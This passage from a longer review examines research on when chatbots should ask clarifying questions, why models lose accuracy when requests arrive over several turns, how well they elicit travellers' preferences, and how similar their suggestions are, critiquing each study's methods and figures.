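On IN3, the trained model did no better than a model that asked about everything. On CLAMBER, which has equal numbers of clear and unclear requests, about a third of the trained model's decisions were wrong. When a question was needed, the model asked about the right missing detail in only 57% to 64% of cases, as judged by another model. CLAIM also handles only the first request in a conversation, so it cannot decide whether to ask a second question.

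*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) tests the decision to ask or answer in shopping conversations where a customer refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant has to work out which one. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two jackets left, a guess scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one leads to a score of 0.9.

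An untrained Qwen model asked questions in 51.9% of the conversations where the item was already clear, but in only 26.1% of those where it wasn't. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help with something else. It scored 0.486 per conversation, lower than the 0.584 of a model that never asked. Studies that only count questions can therefore be misleading, because a model can ask many questions without clarifying anything.

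Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate a program that was given the right item and always asked the most useful question. The trained model asked questions in every unclear conversation and in none of the clear ones, and earned 0.938. Their own method, BACE, then kept this model fixed and trained a small separate component to choose between its draft question and its draft answer. BACE earned 0.940. Its main advantage was in conversations that needed several questions, where other reinforcement-learning methods often answered too soon. But on the 48 hardest conversations, some of which no available questions could settle, it asked the right number of questions and found the right item only 56% of the time.

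These scores are much better than those for open-ended requests because the model doesn't have to do the hardest part, which is working out what the customer could mean. It receives a list of the possible items, and when the reference is clear, the list contains only one. More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule "ask while more than one item is left". The customer is also a script that always answers correctly. "Recommend a dinner menu" comes with no list of possible meanings, so a chatbot would first have to work out which differences between households matter.

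Khebour and Krishnaswamy in effect show that a model can easily decide when to ask once it has a complete list of possible intents and a penalty for each question. CLAIM and AskBench are meant to provide substitutes for that list, and most of their remaining errors are the kind we would expect if those substitutes were incomplete or misleading.

### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this rule among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidelines as defaults that users and developers can override, even implicitly. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model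 could therefore tell it to ask clarifying questions more or less often.

The rules for agents give more weight to harm. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". But OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while limiting side effects, for example by preferring actions they can undo. This fits the calculation above, since an agent that can reverse a wrong guess has less reason to ask first.

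Anthropic's instructions for Claude lean further towards answering than OpenAI's, because they favour a reasonable attempt when only minor details are missing. That suits requests where a wrong guess would do little harm and the user can easily correct it. Neither OpenAI's "appropriate" nor Anthropic's "minor" sets a threshold, so under either rule the model has to estimate how likely a wrong guess is and how much it would matter.

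Written rules also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. If raters keep choosing replies that answer at once, a model can learn to answer at once even when a rule tells it to ask for clarification.

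## Requests completed over several turns

Answering a vague request immediately does little harm if the chatbot can use details added later as well as details given at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving 15 models the same tasks both in a single complete message and in pieces over several turns. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details came in pieces.

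### The snowball problem

One of the tasks comes from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to get there.

Laban and colleagues cut this problem into five pieces:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
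2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the overall goal, and each of the others adds a detail. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given the whole problem and the conversation so far, and each of its messages reveals at most one piece, reworded to fit the conversation. If the tested model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user can answer with the fourth piece. The tested model isn't told that more details are coming, so it may make up a rate and a target after the first message. The conversation ends when the tested model gives the right answer or the simulated user has no pieces left to reveal.

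The researchers prepared 600 instructions for six kinds of task and ran each one ten times per model and condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest available in early 2025. These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the results for each model:

| Task | One complete message | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
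|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Commands to other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The 39% loss is relative to each model's score on the complete message, not 39 percentage points. Better models lost about as much as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its score and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Extended reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%.

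The middle column is a control, in which the models received all the pieces as a list in one message. They kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the task explains little of the loss. The researchers made this result more likely by discarding tasks where the list's score was below 80% of the original's, but they needed some such check to ensure that splitting a task hadn't removed information.

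The scoring also favoured the conversations. Each conversation received the score of its best answer from any turn, according to the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). A model could get the snowball problem wrong four times and still earn full marks on the fifth attempt, whereas a model given the complete message had only one.

### Less able or less reliable?

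Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of the same instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

On average, models' best runs scored 16% lower when a task was spread over several turns, and the gap between their best and worst runs grew by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile score fell from 83 to 71, while the 10th percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

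Laban and colleagues use an example to show why the average alone isn't enough. A model that averages 60% on ten tasks may solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. Another with the same average may solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. They conclude that models in long conversations are mostly like the second, which can do nine of the tasks but often fails at them.

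That conclusion is right within limits, but the measure exaggerates it. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that passes two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten passes to two still has an aptitude of 100. The increase in unreliability therefore mainly shows that the models seldom failed a task in every run, and it doesn't explain why they failed in so many.

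Randomness in how models generate text may be one reason for this unreliability. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete messages fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In multi-turn conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user was also set to the lowest temperature. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

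### Wrong assumptions that stay in the conversation

In one recorded conversation, Llama 3.1 8B had to work out the total calories in some pastries. After the first message, it described four pastries unrelated to the problem. When the user supplied real information, the model interpreted it correctly but also updated the details it had invented. By the end, it was no longer answering the original question and gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the calculation.

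Laban and colleagues name four causes of failures like this. The first is answering too early. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This fits the idea that early guesses make later answers worse. But a correct answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers based the fifths on each conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt fell in the last fifth, which could explain part of the gap.

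The second cause is that models build on their earlier answers instead of starting again. Their final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same request made in a single message. Even correct programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters compared with 668. This is probably the best evidence that old assumptions remain in the answer, because a correct program doesn't need the extra code.

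Third, models make less use of the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. Fourth, long replies seem to lower performance, perhaps because they contain more assumptions. For the same model and instruction, programming conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest 42.5. But failure could also cause the long replies, since a conversation that is going wrong contains more failed answers, which grow longer with each attempt. In the task of writing commands to other software, though, conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest.

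Spreading a request over several turns does not always cause the problem. Laban and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a German document to translate two sentences at a time, and it did no worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact, whereas the melting rate in the snowball problem changes the whole calculation.

A chatbot can become much less reliable when a request is split over just two turns. In a test of 31 instructions, each split into one to eight pieces, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little after that, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight. They also chose instructions detailed enough to split into eight pieces, so the two-piece versions were harder than those of an average instruction.

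### Repeating what the user said

If a model has lost track of the details, the simplest remedy is to repeat them. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
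| A final message restates everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition helped, but neither model returned to its original score. The final restatement is the more revealing test because it came after the ordinary conversation had failed. According to the conference version, it also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the ordinary conversations, and it succeeded in about 43% of those after the restatement.

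A fresh conversation would have fixed many more. GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time when it got the same pieces in one opening message. Even if all of those failures were on tasks that also failed in conversation, starting over would have fixed at least 78% of the failed conversations. The main difference is the conversation before the final message, which includes the model's own wrong answers. This is strong evidence that models have trouble abandoning an early assumption, even when they have every fact they need, including that their answer was wrong.

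Telling the models in advance that the conversation would probably be incomplete and take several turns raised scores by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes badly and put all their requirements in the first message. Users can ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new chat. The vegan host could do this in under a minute, but would first have to realise that the old conversation is part of the problem.

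### Did the models misread the intent?

Liu and colleagues blame misread intent for these failures. Using the formula that separates inferring an intent from carrying it out, they argue that the models can do the tasks but answer as they would for an average user. Details the user leaves out are "simply absent" from the conversation, so a larger model can't recover them. On this view, guessing early is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful single replies, and the solution is to work out what the particular user means.

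That explains why a model guesses after the first message, but not why it is still wrong after the last, when the simulated user has revealed every piece of the request. Models do well when given the same pieces in a list. Liu and colleagues concede later in their paper that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

They also support their argument by claiming that performance falls by a constant 60% or so across the models Laban and colleagues tested. This appears to be a misreading. In the original results, models kept an average of 61% of their performance, and the loss ranged from 34% to about 50%. The mistake is easy to make because the caption describes the column of retained performance as a drop.

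Liu and colleagues tested a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model sees only this request. To guide the mediator, another model compared a few failed conversations with the complete instructions and wrote general rules for rewriting. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% when it received all the details in one message (the paper reports 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.05%). Its average fell to 48.5% when the details were spread over several messages and rose to 72.6% with the mediator, which recovered 57% of the loss.

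The mediator had no information about the user beyond the conversation, so it couldn't have supplied missing details. One of its rules was to gather facts only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". This removed the wrong answers that Laban and colleagues blame. A plain list of the user's messages might have worked better. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% with the mediator, but in the earlier study it scored 84.4% on the same four kinds of task when it received the pieces as a list. The two figures come from separate experiments, and Liu and colleagues did not test a plain list.

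Liu and colleagues tested two other aids on GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised its score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and a program that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5%. Forgetting individual facts is therefore probably not the main difficulty. In the original study, the simulated user chose whichever piece of the request fitted the conversation, but Liu and colleagues believed that the pieces had been shuffled at random, so they also tested them in a logical order. The large losses remained, so a confusing order can't be the cause.

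Intent may still matter when a user replies to a wrong answer with a new fact, because the model may take the reply as approval of everything else in the answer. A person who hears "and two melt every 15 minutes" could make the same mistake. To guard against it, the mediator follows a rule that treats an answer as unsatisfactory unless the user has explicitly approved it.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested more directly whether models know what the user wants. Their simulated users reveal details, change them or switch to a related task. After each turn, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intent, and another model checked the answer. On arithmetic problems, GPT-5.1 was right in 98% to 99% of cases when users only revealed details and in 96% to 98% when they changed one. After task switches, its accuracy fell to between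 82% and 89%.

In these conversations, revealing details over several turns lowered GPT-5.1's score on the final answer by only one point, so misread intent could explain little failure there. Task switches lowered the score by 11 points, and misread intent probably caused much of that drop. In a further test, Tack and colleagues restated the correct current intent at every turn while GPT-5.5 wrote database queries. After task switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the complete request in one message. Restating the intent thus recovered two-thirds of the loss, though any reminder may have produced some of that gain. The remaining third suggests that a cluttered conversation lowers performance even when the model has been told what the user wants.

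### Changes of mind

Real users also suggest changes and then withdraw them. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such moments to 414 of the tasks from Laban and colleagues and tested eight models, several of them from 2026. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through the conversation, the user suggests two bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user then confirms the change, but remains $300 if the user says to ignore it.

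| What the user does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives the complete task in one message | 91.7% |
| Reveals the task over several turns | 55.4% |
| Also asks two questions about a detail | 51.0% |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Models do slightly worse when a user suggests a change and then withdraws it than when the user keeps the change, even though a withdrawn change leaves the task as it was. In one problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had to work out how much more one person earned than another when both completed 20 tasks, one at $0.80 a task and the other at $0.50. The user suggested $0.90 for the first person and then withdrew the suggestion. The model used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another problem, keeping a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the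 user had raised it to 21%.

Chen and colleagues examined tasks that models got right in the plain conversation but wrong when a rejected change was added. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of those wrong answers. The researchers suggest that models treat anything a user has mentioned as still in effect. The examples support this, but the percentage may overstate it because the automatic check also counted mentions in explanations and comments. A wrong answer that included "ignoring the two bags" could have been counted even if the mistake was unrelated.

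Accuracy fell further when users changed their minds more often. In a test with four models, four proposals that the user rejected lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four rounds of harmless questions lowered it by 8.1. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% even when the user proposed and rejected a change within a single complete message.

Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models on full conversations to give the same answers they had given when the whole request came in one message. Average accuracy over the four kinds of conversation rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Accuracy remained lowest in conversations with rejected changes, averaging 38.6%.

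### Forty-five database questions

The newer models differed greatly between tasks. These figures compare one complete message with the plain conversation, without changes of mind:

| Model | Arithmetic | Code | Database queries | Commands to other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 98% → 56% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |
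| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 lost almost nothing on code, and they stayed at 85% or above even after the user changed their mind. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models better at long programming conversations. This is plausible, since programmers constantly add requirements to existing code. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing in plain conversation but dropped to 44% when the user accepted a change. In the code tasks, the change was always a new function name, and a program with the old name counted as wrong even if it worked.

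The database scores look suspicious. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 26B, all got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks right. About 60 of the tasks seem to contain some obstacle that stops all five models. If each model were getting lost in its own way, the scores of such different models should have varied more.

The obstacle could be a real weakness of models, if many of the tasks lead them all to write the same wrong first query and they then fail to abandon it. The test could also be at fault. The simulated user may drop a detail when it rewords a piece of the request, or the scoring may reject a reasonable query because the user never said exactly which columns to return. Chen and colleagues inspected 2,317 messages that revealed a piece and found that 98.6% conveyed the relevant information, so dropped details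 probably aren't common. However, they didn't repeat the control in which models receive the reworded pieces in one message. The totals also don't show whether the five models failed on the same tasks, which would be the first thing to check.

They also scored only the final response, while Laban and colleagues counted the best answer from any turn. A model that solved the task early and then spoiled its answer would fail the new test but pass the earlier one. Because the new test is stricter, we can't use the drop to 55.4% to judge whether models have improved since 2025.

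Tack and colleagues also scored only the end of the conversation, but they found much smaller losses when users merely revealed details. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on problems from GSM8K, the same source as the snowball problem, and from 80% to 76% on database queries from a different source. Their simulated user follows a script, giving the task and at least one detail in the first message, then adding the rest with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The models and the number of turns also differ between the studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the losses depend heavily on how researchers split and word the task.

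Revealing details sometimes lowered scores in their study. On questions that required searching a large collection of documents, it reduced GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%. On arithmetic, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% when users revealed details, changed some and switched tasks twice each, with task switching lowering the score most.

### Wording and search

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of multiple turns. They studied systems that look up documents before answering, running 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and 750 questions that each require several facts. When the system searched with everything the user had said so far, answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs hardly changed.

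Their comparison is

total loss = (complete question − pieces in one message) + (pieces in one message − pieces over several turns).

The first bracket is the loss from rewording the request, and the second is the loss from spreading its pieces over several turns. Averaged over seven search methods, the total loss was 5.1 points on a 100-point measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Rewording lowered the score by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over turns raised it by about 0.6. On this evidence, rewording accounts for the whole net loss, the opposite of what Laban and colleagues found.

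Part of the reason is that some of the reworded pieces resemble riddles. One refers to a show's creator as "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", which gives a search engine little to match. Rewording alone lowered the score of a simple keyword search by 11.7 points. Several turns also meant several searches, and later ones sometimes found what an earlier one had missed, which hid some of the conversation's negative effect. When Handa and Azad compared cases in which the system had found every necessary document, answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower.

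Repeating earlier turns worked better here than in the original study. It fully restored performance for search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, and partly restored it for the others.

### How real users differ

All of these experiments use simulated users, who follow their instructions far more faithfully than people do. Laban and colleagues call their test a "controlled underspecification stress test" and warn against treating it as a measurement of ordinary conversations. They still believe it underestimates how often models get lost. There are good reasons for this belief and for the opposite one.

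The simulations are too easy, partly because the simulated users always reveal everything in the end. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were given a complete instruction to have a chatbot carry out, and they passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Real users also misunderstand terms, lose patience and leave. Some don't know what they want, whereas every simulated user has a fixed goal and states it in the first message.

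In other respects the simulations are too hard. Chen and colleagues adapted a prompt from the original study that describes the simulated user as "inherently lazy" and tells it not to be proactive. Their version also tells it to ignore anything the assistant has guessed or calculated. If the assistant assumes that Jay wants 100 snowballs, the simulated user may mention his sister instead of correcting the number. A real user would be more likely to say "no, 60".

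People also rarely give facts one at a time. Someone with Jay's problem would probably give the snowball rate and the target together, because the question makes no sense without them. And most of the simulated tasks have one correct answer, so a single wrong detail can reduce the score to zero, whereas a dinner menu with one unsuitable dish is still mostly useful.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the user can recognise a wrong answer. The vegan host will see the lamb on the menu and object, so the simulations probably exaggerate the problem in that case. But someone who can't read code may accept the first database query that runs, and end the conversation after one turn without having given most of the details.

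## Exploratory and personal requests

Requests for holiday, gift or book recommendations have no single correct answer. Two people who ask for a hotel in Austin on the same dates may want different hotels, and a chatbot has to learn something about each person to know which to suggest.

### Booking trips for simulated users

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models find out what a traveller wants before choosing bookings. GPT-4o plays the traveller. Its first message gives the route, the dates and what to book, such as a flight and a restaurant, and says that money is tight. The message leaves out the traveller's two to four preferences for each booking, and later messages only hint at them. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule.

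The model has up to 20 turns, and on each one it can search a mock database, message the traveller or choose an option. The database holds 18 options for each booking. Three meet every preference, and the cheapest of these counts as the best. Ten violate at least one preference, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a 1,000-hour flight for a million dollars.

If the model asks about something specific that the traveller cares about, the traveller hints at one preference. If it asks something general, such as whether they have any preferences for the car, they reply that the question is too vague. After three turns without a useful question, they volunteer a preference. These are the results for six of the 11 models:

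| Model | Bookings that met every preference | Preferences uncovered by asking | Preferences the traveller volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 23.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.8% | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9% | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |

Across all 11 models, about 22% of bookings met every preference (20% in the abstract). This is the share of single bookings, so the share of whole trips that suited the traveller is probably lower. A program that found the list of options, skipped the absurd ones and picked at random from the other 13 would do about as well, at 23%. Only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude clearly beat that, though failed searches may have lowered some of the other models' scores.

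Qian and colleagues also ran a version in which models could offer several options for each booking and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 72.5% because it covered more of the list, even though the share of the traveller's preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%.

### One trip to New York

In one recorded conversation, Claude plans a trip from Los Angeles to New York that involves three bookings, with four preferences for each. It searches for flights, cars and restaurants, then asks about connections, airlines, amenities and bags in one message. The traveller answers only the first question, saying a connection is fine if it means seeing a different airport. Claude repeats the other three questions, and the traveller calls them too vague. Claude then asks only about a checked suitcase, and the traveller doesn't mind either way.

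Claude then asks about airlines for the third time, now as the only question in the message, and the traveller says they like United. Claude asks one more question and learns that they would pay extra to avoid a long layover. It then chooses the best flight on the list, although it still doesn't know one of the traveller's four flight preferences.

This was one of the successes, but it also shows a problem with the test. A real traveller would have named United the first time. The simulated one reveals at most one preference per message, however many questions the message contains. Three searches and three choices leave 14 turns to uncover the New York trip's 12 preferences, so a model would have to uncover one with almost every message. The rules therefore partly explain the low share of preferences uncovered, and real people would probably reveal more.

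The rules don't explain everything, because the models often chose long before they ran out of turns. When GPT-4o found a suitable option, it took about four turns on average. Allowing more turns didn't reliably improve scores either. In another recorded conversation, DeepSeek-V3 asked how many people would be staying in an apartment in Austin and got no clear answer. It picked an apartment anyway, then chose a rental car without asking anything, and both choices were wrong.

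*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports better results. Across its three tasks, models could generally uncover users' hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied greatly by task. A broader test of newer models, *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the same task to simulated users with different needs. Among the 20 models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, those that did the task well did not necessarily meet the user's individual needs, and a model that met them well in one field could do worse in another.

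Deng and colleagues adapted some of their travel tasks from *UserBench* but left its original score out of their main comparison of task performance. Some of their travellers want to compare options for longer or put off deciding, and an assistant that respected this would appear to fail because the score requires the model to record a choice.

### When the user doesn't know yet

The essay writer in *DiscoverLLM* had to discover their preferences by reacting to drafts, while the travellers in *UserBench* have all of theirs from the start and only have to reveal them. Kim and colleagues model users like the essay writer as having some intents they can state and others they would adopt if a reply suggested them. For example, someone who wants a story about a pet can't ask for a cat if they haven't thought of one, but may realise they wanted one if the chatbot suggests it.

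A clarifying question works for the vegan host, who knows the guests' diets, but the undecided user needs something to react to. One successful *UserBench* conversation comes close to this. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B showed the traveller three hotels in San Francisco, and the traveller said they liked places rated around 7 out of 10. The model then described the rooms, and the traveller was drawn to one that offered more space and flexibility. The model chose that hotel, which was the best on the list.

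Answering an exploratory request directly can therefore be a good way to start, even if the first suggestions are wrong. But the suggestions have to differ enough for the chatbot to learn about the user's taste and for the user to see what else is possible.

### The river of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots' suggestions are often similar. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They measured similarity with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

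Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

The sameness is real but smaller than the raw similarity scores suggest, because Jiang and colleagues offered only a weak comparison: answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of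 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% scored above 0.8, in a setting meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids similarity scores. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, the share was 90.2%. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers, it is unclear whether the models are more repetitive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that an AI had written most of them.

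Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had a better source, a collection of answers that volunteers had written for an older project. They compared these with answers from 23 open models to 390 requests in 13 languages:

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

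The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Asking a second chatbot therefore adds some variety, but less than asking a second person. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could raise their similarity. Davey and colleagues ruled this out for repeated answers from one model by cutting every answer to the same length, but they didn't report the same check for different models. In Basque, however, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

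### Where the sameness comes from

Preference training seems to discourage clarifying questions, and it could also make models' answers more similar. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by measuring two families of open models after each stage of training. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which models learn to follow instructions by imitating examples. Preference training and later reinforcement learning increased the similarity only modestly.

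To test whether the examples were the cause, the researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained only to continue text and trained it on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still tended to repeat one comparison for each of four topics, including time, but not for hope.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic. When it was the one the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the metaphor was strange, the model did not adopt it. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river 48% of the time, and the researchers had to repeat the sandwich metaphor five to seven times before the model used it.

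Fortier and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to favour certain answers comes from the text it was first trained on, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. Their detailed experiment covers one small model and five metaphors, so the finding may not apply to suggestions for menus or holidays. Their preliminary analysis also found that the most frequent metaphor in the training text isn't always the one the model favours. Still, if they are right, a chatbot could suggest roast chicken to almost everyone even if no rater preferred it.

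Jiang and colleagues suspect that preference training adds to the problem by scoring some good answers above others that people like just as much. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from the kind of model that developers use in training. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people had rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens when the range of ratings is narrow, so the result is only weak evidence for their suspicion.

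Asking for something unusual helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. For a personal request, an unusual answer isn't necessarily better, since someone like the vegan host only needs a menu without the lamb.

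### Whom the default answer suits

Malaviya and colleagues studied whom default answers suit by having GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 requests for each of several traits, such as age or income, without any information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. As already mentioned, there were signs that default answers favour Western and affluent users. The answers also suited people with a basic grasp of the topic better than experts, and appeared to suit young and middle-aged adults best.

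The evidence is weaker for income than for age or culture. On a sample of 25 requests per trait, Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. The claim about income therefore depends almost entirely on one model's ratings of another model.

Malaviya and colleagues also showed judges the user's details without changing the answers. Without the details, model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. With the details, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%. Human judges' preferences hardly changed, and they still favored Gemini's answers by 51% to 41%. They switched to GPT-4o when the models answering the requests also had the details, so knowing more about the user mattered to people mainly when it changed the answers.

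With details, judges also gave more relevant reasons, and the share of verdicts based on style, length or formatting fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This matters for training because a rater who doesn't know who a holiday plan is for can judge little beyond how good it looks.

### What people ask next

Users who get an unsuitable suggestion often reply with another request, but so do users who are happily exploring. Kim, Choi and colleagues tried to tell the two groups apart using records from Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. They sampled pairs of consecutive queries from January and February 2024, and eight trained evaluators rated the answer to the first query in each pair. GPT-4 then classified the second query in each of 2,061 pairs by its purpose and by what it changed.

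Users most often followed up to explore the topic further. Ratings were lower when users restated what they had meant, reacted to the answer itself, or removed or replaced one of their conditions. In one restatement, a user asked which type of dishwasher newlyweds preferred, got an answer about capacity, and asked again for the name of a product. Another user complained, "I was talking about dishwashers, not Galaxy Tabs".

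Narrowing a request was not one of these warning signs. A user who asks for a housewarming gift for newlyweds and then adds a budget of 50,000 won may simply be taking the next step. A company that counted every follow-up as a complaint would misread much of what its users do. An added detail also doesn't always show that the chatbot should have asked for it first.

The ratings came from outsiders who had to guess what users wanted, so they may differ from users' own judgments. The researchers also removed 239 of the original 2,300 pairs because the evaluators couldn't work out the intent or thought the engine had failed completely. These pairs probably included many of the vaguest requests. GPT-4 put only about 73% of follow-ups in the right category, so the study is better evidence of a general pattern than of whether a particular user was unhappy.

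### When the chatbot already knows

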